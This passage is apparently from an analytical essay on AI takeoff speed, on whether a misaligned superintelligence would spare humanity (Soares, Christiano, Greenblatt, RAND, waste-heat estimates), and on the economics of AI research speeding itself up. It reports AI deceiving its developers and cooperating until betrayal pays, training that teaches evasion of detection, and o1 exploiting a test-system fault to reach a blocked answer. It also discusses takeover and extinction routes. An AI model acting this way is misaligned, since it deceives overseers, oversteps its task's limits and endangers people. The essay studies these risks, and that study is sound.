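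Pinker's point about uneven abilities supports a gradual takeoff. If AI does nine of ten research tasks brilliantly and the tenth badly, people still have to do the tenth, and they have time to see what the AI can do in the other nine. Alexander accepts that AI is at such a stage now, but expects continued improvement to eventually raise even its weakest abilities above human level.

### What a gradual takeoff would change

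If the rise takes years, developers can study AI systems that are slightly less capable than people and correct faults that are not yet disastrous. Governments can see what is coming and pass laws. In a hard takeoff, the first attempt to give a superintelligence acceptable goals would have to succeed, and developers would have no comparable system to practise on. A gradual takeoff therefore makes the scenario's second claim, that people have no time to notice and correct mistakes, much less likely.

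A few years is a short time for a government, though. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, so it took longer than Davidson's central estimate for the step from 20 percent of tasks to all of them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions would have to be made much faster than human institutions were designed for, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

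It also matters whether people learn the right lesson from early failures. If developers catch a weak system lying to them, they can train it not to lie. The training may make it honest or better at avoiding detection, and the developers may not be able to tell which. Bostrom's example of an AI that cooperates until it no longer gains by doing so applies equally if the rise takes ten years. Ten years of good behaviour might even make people trust the AI more than they should.

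A gradual takeoff would also produce more systems to worry about. One careful project might control the outcome of a hard takeoff, but a gradual one would leave many companies and governments with powerful AI, all under pressure not to fall behind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* ends with a comment by Raemon, who finds Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. In that world, plans would go out of date as the situation changed, and fairly simple AI systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence existed. Even if people solved that problem, they would still need a plan for the superintelligence.

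People might also lose the ability to turn AI off gradually, with no sudden event. Over several years, companies could hand their payments, deliveries and power grids to AI because it did the work better, and lay off the staff who used to do it. By the time a serious warning came, switching the systems off might cause a disaster.

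## 2022 to 2026: whether a superintelligence would leave people alive

If a misaligned superintelligence emerged, suddenly or gradually, and nobody could switch it off, people would lose control of their future but might still be alive. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Some researchers who also fear a takeover think extinction is much less likely. They disagree with MIRI largely about whether the AI would care about people even a billionth as much as it cares about everything else, because keeping them alive might take no more than a billionth of its resources.

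### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, collected the arguments for extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can better achieve its goals with more resources, and gives three reasons why it would not leave people alone.

The first is that living things contain energy. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a square metre receives from the Sun in a day. That is roughly right for an average piece of land. But all life on Earth holds only about as much chemical energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days, so burning it would hardly speed up a large industry. Soares answers that an indifferent AI can use both the biosphere and the Sun, provided that it gets more energy out of the biosphere than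 it spends collecting it.

Second, people could die from something the AI does elsewhere. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that when such an AI uses the world's resources, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The third reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Soares thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. The deaths would then be deliberate rather than a side effect. A commenter under Soares's post also doubted that killing would be easier, arguing that an AI with a huge industry could assign several superintelligent guards to every person for less than a trillionth of its resources. The commenter is probably right if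 the AI has already won, but not if it is still weak enough to be defeated.

Soares expects readers to object that people haven't killed all the cows. He replies that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that horses fared worse once there were cars. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Many of those left are alive because people like having them around. Soares agrees that an AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

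Yudkowsky and Soares retold the argument for a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to the chapter on an AI's motives, gives two of the chapter's main points, that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The book also contains a story about an AI called Sable. According to a *Book review* on Tom Johnson's site I'd Rather Be Writing, the story ends with Sable developing molecular machines and fusion reactors. Its power plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a real superintelligence would kill people, any more than an Aztec warrior could have foreseen what a Spanish gun would do. But the heating in the story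 follows from ordinary physics, so we can calculate how much industry would cause it.

### The waste-heat calculation

Almost all the energy that machines use, including for computing, ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out that the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. If the planet takes in more heat than it radiates, it warms up until the two are equal again.

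People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Energy use would therefore have to grow 6,000-fold to match the Sun, which takes between 12 and 13 doublings. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a first estimate of the new surface temperature is

*T* = 288 × (1 + *P*/*S*)^¼,

where 288 kelvin (15 °C) is the present average, *P* is the heat from energy use and *S* is the absorbed sunlight.

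| Doublings of today's energy use | Heat released, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Average surface temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 15 °C |
| 7 | 2% | 1.5 °C | 17 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C | 27 °C |
| 12.5 | about 100% | about 54 °C | about 69 °C |
| 13.5 | about 190% | about 90 °C | above 100 °C |

These figures are probably too low. They assume the atmosphere keeps trapping the same proportion of heat, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. After ten doublings, farming would fail over much of the world, though some people might survive near the poles. After thirteen, nobody could live outside a cooled shelter.

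Waste heat has so far had a tiny warming effect, except locally. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* cites a calculation by the atmospheric scientist Mark Flanner that waste heat could warm industrialised regions by 0.4 to 0.9 °C by 2100. Several other things would have to be true for this warming to kill everyone.

The AI would need a suitable source of energy. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add little heat. At 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would run out in less than a week. Fusion could supply that much power for millions of years from the heavy hydrogen in seawater, and an AI could also beam power down from solar collectors in space. The scenario therefore depends on fusion or space solar power becoming cheap enough to build on an enormous scale.

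Industry would also have to keep doubling. At 2 percent growth a year, energy use would take more than 400 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs. Self-replicating robots could make this much faster. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with abundant AI labour but today's physical technology, the number of robots might double in about a year. If energy use also doubled every year, it would reach that level in 13 years, plus the time robots took to grow from a small fraction of the economy to most of it. These are very rough guesses. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that almost nobody tries to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need.

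Finally, the growth would have to stay on Earth. The Sun gives out about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs, and factories in space can radiate their heat away without warming the Earth. Heat is bad for machines as well as people, so the AI would have a reason to move its industry elsewhere. But the heat might kill people before it damaged the machines, because computer chips can run at temperatures that would quickly kill a person. If launching factories stayed expensive until the industry was already very large, the first ten or twelve doublings would have to happen on Earth.

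The mechanism doesn't require malice or a single decision to kill anyone. Each new power plant would do only a little more harm than the last. But an AI could stop at seven doublings, or build the next plant in orbit, if it had any reason to. The argument is then about how much the AI would give up by doing so.

### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano answered Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought rapid industrial growth was a more plausible threat to people than a Dyson sphere, and a far more important one than the AI's use of the energy in their bodies. But he wanted Soares to estimate how much the AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing people would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

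The gain is so small because most of what a superintelligence could eventually use is not on Earth. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach only over billions of years. An AI that starts a year late loses roughly one part in a few billion of the galaxies it might have reached, and one that starts a month late loses about a twelfth of that.

Christiano argued that most societies would give up a trillionth of their resources to avoid wiping out creatures they hardly care about, and that an AI might too. For humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year, far less than people spend on protecting wildlife or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If killing people gains the AI almost nothing, even a very weak preference for or against them matters more than the resources. He accused Soares of ignoring this question, which he considered the crux.

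Yudkowsky replied to a cruder version of the argument in 2024. Some supporters of faster AI development say that the Solar System is so big that superintelligences won't need the Earth. In a thread that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculated how much of the Sun's output the Earth intercepts. Sunlight spreads over a sphere with a radius equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc of it:

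(6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth would give up this fraction of its income. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault then had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he would need a reason to want to, beyond being rich.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the Solar System would not protect people from an AI with no concern for them, which is the narrow point he meant to make. This doesn't answer Christiano, who argued that an AI was quite likely to have some concern. Yudkowsky himself noted that the size of the Sun hardly matters if an AI does care. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so such an AI could keep everyone alive without drawing on the rest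 of the Solar System.

People might survive if a superintelligence used only a few gigawatts and then stopped. Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Second, developers train AI systems on increasingly hard problems, which rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, for instance, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found another fault in the test system and used it to restart the program and get the answer. This is evidence of persistence within a task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep acquiring energy after finishing its task, or whether it would reject a solution that its instructions ruled out.

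### Would a little concern be enough?

MIRI's writers argue that an AI would care only about its own projects, and that even if it had a small amount of concern for people, it would probably be the wrong kind. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the book's supplement, says an AI might develop a drive that resembles conservation. But people who love nature would still like to get rid of the parasites that cause animals so much pain, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change people first to suit its other preferences.

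Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that set aside a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want" could interpret this in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might put copies of everyone's minds into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the system became dictator forever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. They use these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, to show that few kinds of concern for people would lead to good lives for them.

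This is a stronger argument about whether people would flourish than about whether they would survive, since in several of the examples people are still alive, at least for a while. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he would still count it as killing people if the AI then built an improved imitation of humanity. So part of the disagreement is about what survival means, and someone who mainly wants to know whether their children will be alive could find Christiano's definition more useful.

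Christiano and Soares also disagree about where an AI's preferences come from. Christiano thinks that preferences form in a messy way, and that a mind could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. He argues that humans, the only example we have of minds at this level, do care slightly about much weaker creatures. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and then reward them for being considerate, which seems to him at least as likely to produce some kindness as natural selection was. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a form that lasts as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

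Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence. Current models often behave considerately, but MIRI expects this to change once an AI has many more options, and the models' behaviour in ordinary use can't rule that out. Still, anyone who confidently predicts extinction has to assume that the AI's concern for people will be almost exactly zero, or will take a form that does them no good, and that isn't obvious from how today's systems are trained. Christiano could accept a 50 percent chance that an AI wouldn't care even a bit, but not 90 percent.

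He also didn't think indifference was the most likely reason for people to die. He found three others more likely:

- Powerful AIs fight each other, and one that spares people loses time or resources it needs to win.
- A fairly weak AI kills many people during its takeover, because it needs to carry out threats or can't otherwise be sure that people won't stop it.
- The AI has some preference that conflicts with people's survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or being too impatient to wait a month.

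The first of these weakens Soares's own calculation of how much a delay matters. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to AIs as a group, but an AI at war with another could lose everything because of it. Soares expected such wars to be short, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. A world with one dominant AI, which many people find the most frightening, might therefore be safer for people in this respect than a world with many competing AIs.

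### Trade with ants

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them because they were useful. A common reply, which is a version of the analogy with builders and an anthill, is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who founded AI Impacts, thinks this is because people have no way to make ants an offer, not because ants have nothing useful to provide. Ants could clean inside buried pipes, chase other insects off crops, mend things in narrow cracks and spy on people. They could also agree to stay out of kitchens, so that people wouldn't have to kill them. People would gladly give them sugar in return.

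People can't trade with ants because they can't talk to them, but AI systems can talk to people. An AI that was about to flood a valley could also warn people so that they could leave, which the builders in the analogy can't do for the ants. Even a very small benefit from having people out of the way, or a very small reluctance to kill them, might be enough for it to send the warning.

But Grace's argument shows only that trade would be possible, and a superintelligence might stop benefiting from it. People would have a reason to hire talking ants because they can't make ant-sized robots that are as cheap and agile. A superintelligence that could make better workers than people would not have that reason to hire people, and Grace accepts that people might eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us.

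Economists have a famous reason for thinking that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. It is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Work needed for 30 of each, without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
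| Work needed for 30 of each, with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is smaller for hot dogs than for buns. If it makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food for less work. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that did everything better than people could still gain by leaving them the work where its advantage was smallest.

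The law assumes that the Sylvanians survive and that Freedonia can't take their land. Suppose a field grows enough food for one person, whose work is worth 5 units a year to an AI. The same field covered with machinery would earn the AI 100. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, and the AI would gain by hiring them if the field had no other use. But it would gain 95 more a year by taking the field and letting the person starve. The same thing happened to horses. They could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

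People who own property don't need to work for a living, though. If the person in the example owned the field, they could rent it to the AI for, say, 90 units a year and buy food from somewhere else. Both sides would gain. This depends on whether the AI respects their ownership, and Yudkowsky's example of Europeans in the Americas suggests that a much stronger party may find it cheaper to take land than to pay for it. If, as Hanson argues, AIs would need property rights to deal with one another, that need would give people some protection in a world of many AIs, unless the AIs could agree to protect only each other's property. It would not protect people from a single AI without rivals.

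### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to combine these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. By extinction he means the takeover leading to every human dying within 300 years. He counts an AI changing someone into a very different person without their consent as death, which brings his definition closer to Soares's.

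He considers three causes:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI actively wants to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No single figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt's extinction estimate is roughly the sum of the right-hand column. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects an average of 35 percent of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

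Only the first row clearly describes incidental destruction. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. But he puts the chance that they have at least a small motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive is enough at about 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 70 percent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. He then adjusts the figure upwards because some AIs might care a good deal more, or might not want to expand quickly.

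A small motive to keep people alive could fail in several ways. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seems a serious loss. Several AIs might be in an industrial race in which none can slow down without falling behind. Or an otherwise competent AI might never get round to something so unimportant to it, as large organisations often neglect small tasks that are nobody's job. Even if the motive worked, people might not keep the Earth as it is. Greenblatt guesses that preserving the planet would take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, but that keeping people as digital copies might take only about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little might boil the oceans and save people in a shelter.

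The 85 percent is the most doubtful number in the calculation, and nobody knows how to measure it. It includes the chance that an AI cares about people, but also the chance that someone else would give it something in return for sparing them. That might happen through a deal with aliens it meets later, or through acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will reason in the same way. A commenter under the notes gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have even a small motive of any of these kinds. If we replace the 85 percent with 12 percent in Greenblatt's calculation and change nothing else, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from about 70 percent to about 10 percent, and the likely result changes from survival to death.

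Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and very speculative. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, but he later lowered this to about 20 percent. Levin responded to the 2025 notes in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* with a much higher expected death toll after a takeover, about 89 percent. These numbers are the writers' judgments rather than measurements, and they reflect which steps matter most to each writer. All of them assume a takeover, so none of them is the overall chance that AI will kill everyone.

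### RAND's three routes to extinction

In 2025 the research organisation RAND studied what it would physically take to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who describes the study in Scientific American, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and the team began as sceptics. They asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

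They concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 that exist. There are too many people, too widely scattered, for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. They considered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000, far more than the species needs to recover, but an AI might design several pathogens that together killed nearly everyone. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

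The climate was the most serious case. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as a "true extinction threat".

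Vermeer emphasised that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the means to carry on after society collapsed. At first sight, the first requirement contradicts the idea of extinction as a side effect.

An AI that caused a single disaster as a side effect of something else, even one as bad as a nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, just as construction work leaves most ants alive. This counts against some versions of the claim that a superintelligence would leave no one alive.

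But the result applies only to the three routes that the team studied, which do not include waste heat. Nuclear war and engineered diseases involve weapons, so it is not surprising that they require an intention to kill. The finding about the third route, greenhouse gases, depends on the size of the economy. Today's factories and electrical equipment release roughly 25,000 tonnes a year of two of the most potent, sulphur hexafluoride and carbon tetrafluoride. At that rate, nobody could reach a few hundred million tonnes by accident. But an economy a thousand times as large that leaked them in the same proportion would release 300 million tonnes in about twelve years, so an AI could reach that total through neglect, without the intent that RAND found necessary.

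The team also looked for ways an AI could cause extinction while people resisted. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replies that once people had lost control, the AI would have no reason to hurry. It could take centuries to do what the AI in RAND's analysis had to do before anyone stopped it. The group's historical examples are genocides, which are deliberate, but its point about time applies equally to slow damage from a growing industry, since survivors in the Arctic might live through the first ten doublings of energy use and die during the next three.

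RAND's fourth requirement also matters for an AI with no wish to kill anyone. As long as people run its power stations and make its chips, the AI would harm its own projects by letting them die, so it would need to keep farms and cities going even if it were indifferent to people. That protection would last only until robots could do the work, including building more robots.

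## 2023 to 2026: whether AI research now speeds itself up

In 2013 Yudkowsky had only indirect evidence about the returns on self-improvement. By 2026 language models wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, so economists had data for their equations and the companies could measure the models' effect on their work. The results bear on the scenario's first two claims, that AI research reinforces itself and that AI's abilities then rise too fast for people to correct mistakes.

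Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development: improving the software, designing better chips and, together with robots, building more chips. Most recent work is about software, because a company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), considers what would happen once AI could handle the whole process, from choosing research questions to testing the new model. Sceptics often point to limits on hardware, so the outcome depends largely on whether better software alone could keep the loop going.

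### The threshold

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless more researchers join.

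Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that needs half as much computation lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the extra labour and divides it by 2^β because the problems get harder. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

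Substituting *A* for *L* leaves *A* to the power 1 + λ − β, which is the growth exponent *p*. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β. If research labour doubles once and then stays constant, the growth rate jumps by a factor of 2^λ, then falls by a factor of 2^β each time efficiency doubles, so it returns to its original value after λ/β doublings. Both *p* and *r* exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

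Papers differ on which of the two they call "r". Ord uses the letter for 1 + λ − β, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for λ/β. The two are equal when β is 1 but can otherwise be far apart. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and *p* is only 1.2. If efficiency grows threefold a year at the start, the equation has it reaching infinity after about 4.6 years. Mistaking 1.5 for the exponent would shorten that to about 1.8 years.

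In this model, the number of AI researchers a company can run grows, but none of them has to become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

If *p* = 1.5 and efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, the first doubling takes about 6.4 months, and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before. After 1.6 years, efficiency has risen a hundredfold and its growth rate is ten times its starting value. After 1.8 years, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity.

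Ord objects that such an equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real AI system can't help with research until someone has built it. He compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, which gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second because sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI research the steps can last months. If each generation takes at least three months, at most seven fit into 1.8 years, and seven finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

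The table shows how much difference this makes. The last column assumes that a new model takes over the research every three months and that the growth rate stays constant in between.

| Years since the start | Efficiency with steady threefold growth | Efficiency with *p* = 1.5, continuous | Efficiency with *p* = 1.5, three-month cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
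| 1.5 | 5.2 | 32 | 15 |
| 1.75 | 6.8 | 670 | 42 |
| 2 | 9 | already infinite | 250 |
| 2.25 | 12 | already infinite | about 19,000 |

The three-month minimum removes the infinity but delays the explosion by only about five months, because the equation still lets the gain per generation grow without limit. The ninth generation improves efficiency 76-fold. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation would improve efficiency by a fixed proportion once the cycle can't get any shorter. Growth would then settle into a fast exponential, as Solomonoff's doublings do if none can take less than a month.

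Cycles of self-improvement vary widely in length. It might take decades to design a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months to find a better way of training models. An AI can rewrite the program that surrounds it in seconds, but Ord expects this loop to stop producing gains quickly, since the model itself stays the same. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

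A minimum cycle time doesn't make the process safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that pace, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Estimates of the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in 2025 for three subfields of AI research, using the number of people publishing papers in each as a measure of research labour. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But two of the three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4, and the other starts just above it.

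Chan and colleagues then calculated how fast progress would be if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They averaged the central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

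The value of λ is oddly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists include λ in the model to allow for duplicated work and normally expect it to be no more than 1. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months rather than 17. A true *r* below 1 would matter much more, because research would then not keep accelerating.

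Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also assume that a more capable AI is worth a proportionally larger number of ordinary researchers, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and models in one research test used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed at the leading companies. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. Economists have checked their equations for research progress against industries that improve by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the same equations hold when the workforce grows a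 thousandfold.

### Chips, data and the tasks left over

AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least a hundredth the size of the largest training run. A company with enough chips for 200 such experiments a year can still run only 200 after it gains a million AI researchers. They may choose better experiments, but most of them will have to wait for computing time.

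It is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they do, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't ease this constraint by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. But developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

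Algorithmic progress may also depend on a growing supply of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some of the best ideas, including the transformer, help mainly when a developer has a great many chips. If the supply stopped growing, new ideas might therefore bring much smaller gains. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed number, they would have had a reason to look for other methods.

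Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers work around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works because checking such an answer is easier than finding it. Much of AI research is programming, so a data shortage may slow the research loop less than it slows fields such as biology.

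Finally, AI might do only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two necessary steps. If both need the same amount of computing and AI cuts one to almost nothing, the total only halves, and improving that step further barely reduces it. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI moves quickly through the tasks it is good at until another task holds up the work. For the same reason, AI could rapidly get better at speeding up code and solving mathematical problems without improving as quickly at most jobs.

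### Does a better model pay for itself?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a direct test of whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their reasoning is roughly that, on past trends, software has to become about 15 percent more efficient to raise the index by one point. Research effort and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort. If a model that is one point better makes research at least 15 percent more productive, that gain is enough to reach the next point, and progress can keep speeding up without more people or chips. If the gain is smaller, the company has to add people or chips.

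The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, nobody had firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), well below 15 percent.

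The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and engineering is only one part of research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The true shortfall may therefore be larger than it looks.

But the threshold is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that research effort and efficiency grow at the same rate (*r* = 1). With *r* = 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025. A point gained in 2026 probably helps research more than a point gained in 2025, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the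 loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, but that it was getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to do so autonomously at some point. But he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

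That is a much larger gap than the one between 9 and 15 percent, and it depends on how useful AI really is to researchers. In the equation Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. This is near the low end of what technical workers told METR, so it is not an extreme assumption.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's own published figures on how often its models completed research tasks without help. They succeeded 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. In METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 80 percent of programming tasks that take people three hours.

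Research consists of many steps in a row. If each step has this 86 percent success rate and a single failure ruins the result, a project of eight steps succeeds only 30 percent of the time. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes would do much better, and so would agents that hand only the difficult steps to a person.

Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are not really comparable. METR gives a model clear tasks with definite tests of success, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may step in because the model has misunderstood something that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to whether AI can do research alone. But they are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up supervised research, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save its user most of the day.

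He also argues that AI research has diminishing returns and needs exponentially more chips and money to keep going. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely but don't rule one out, because one can still happen with a large β if λ is larger.

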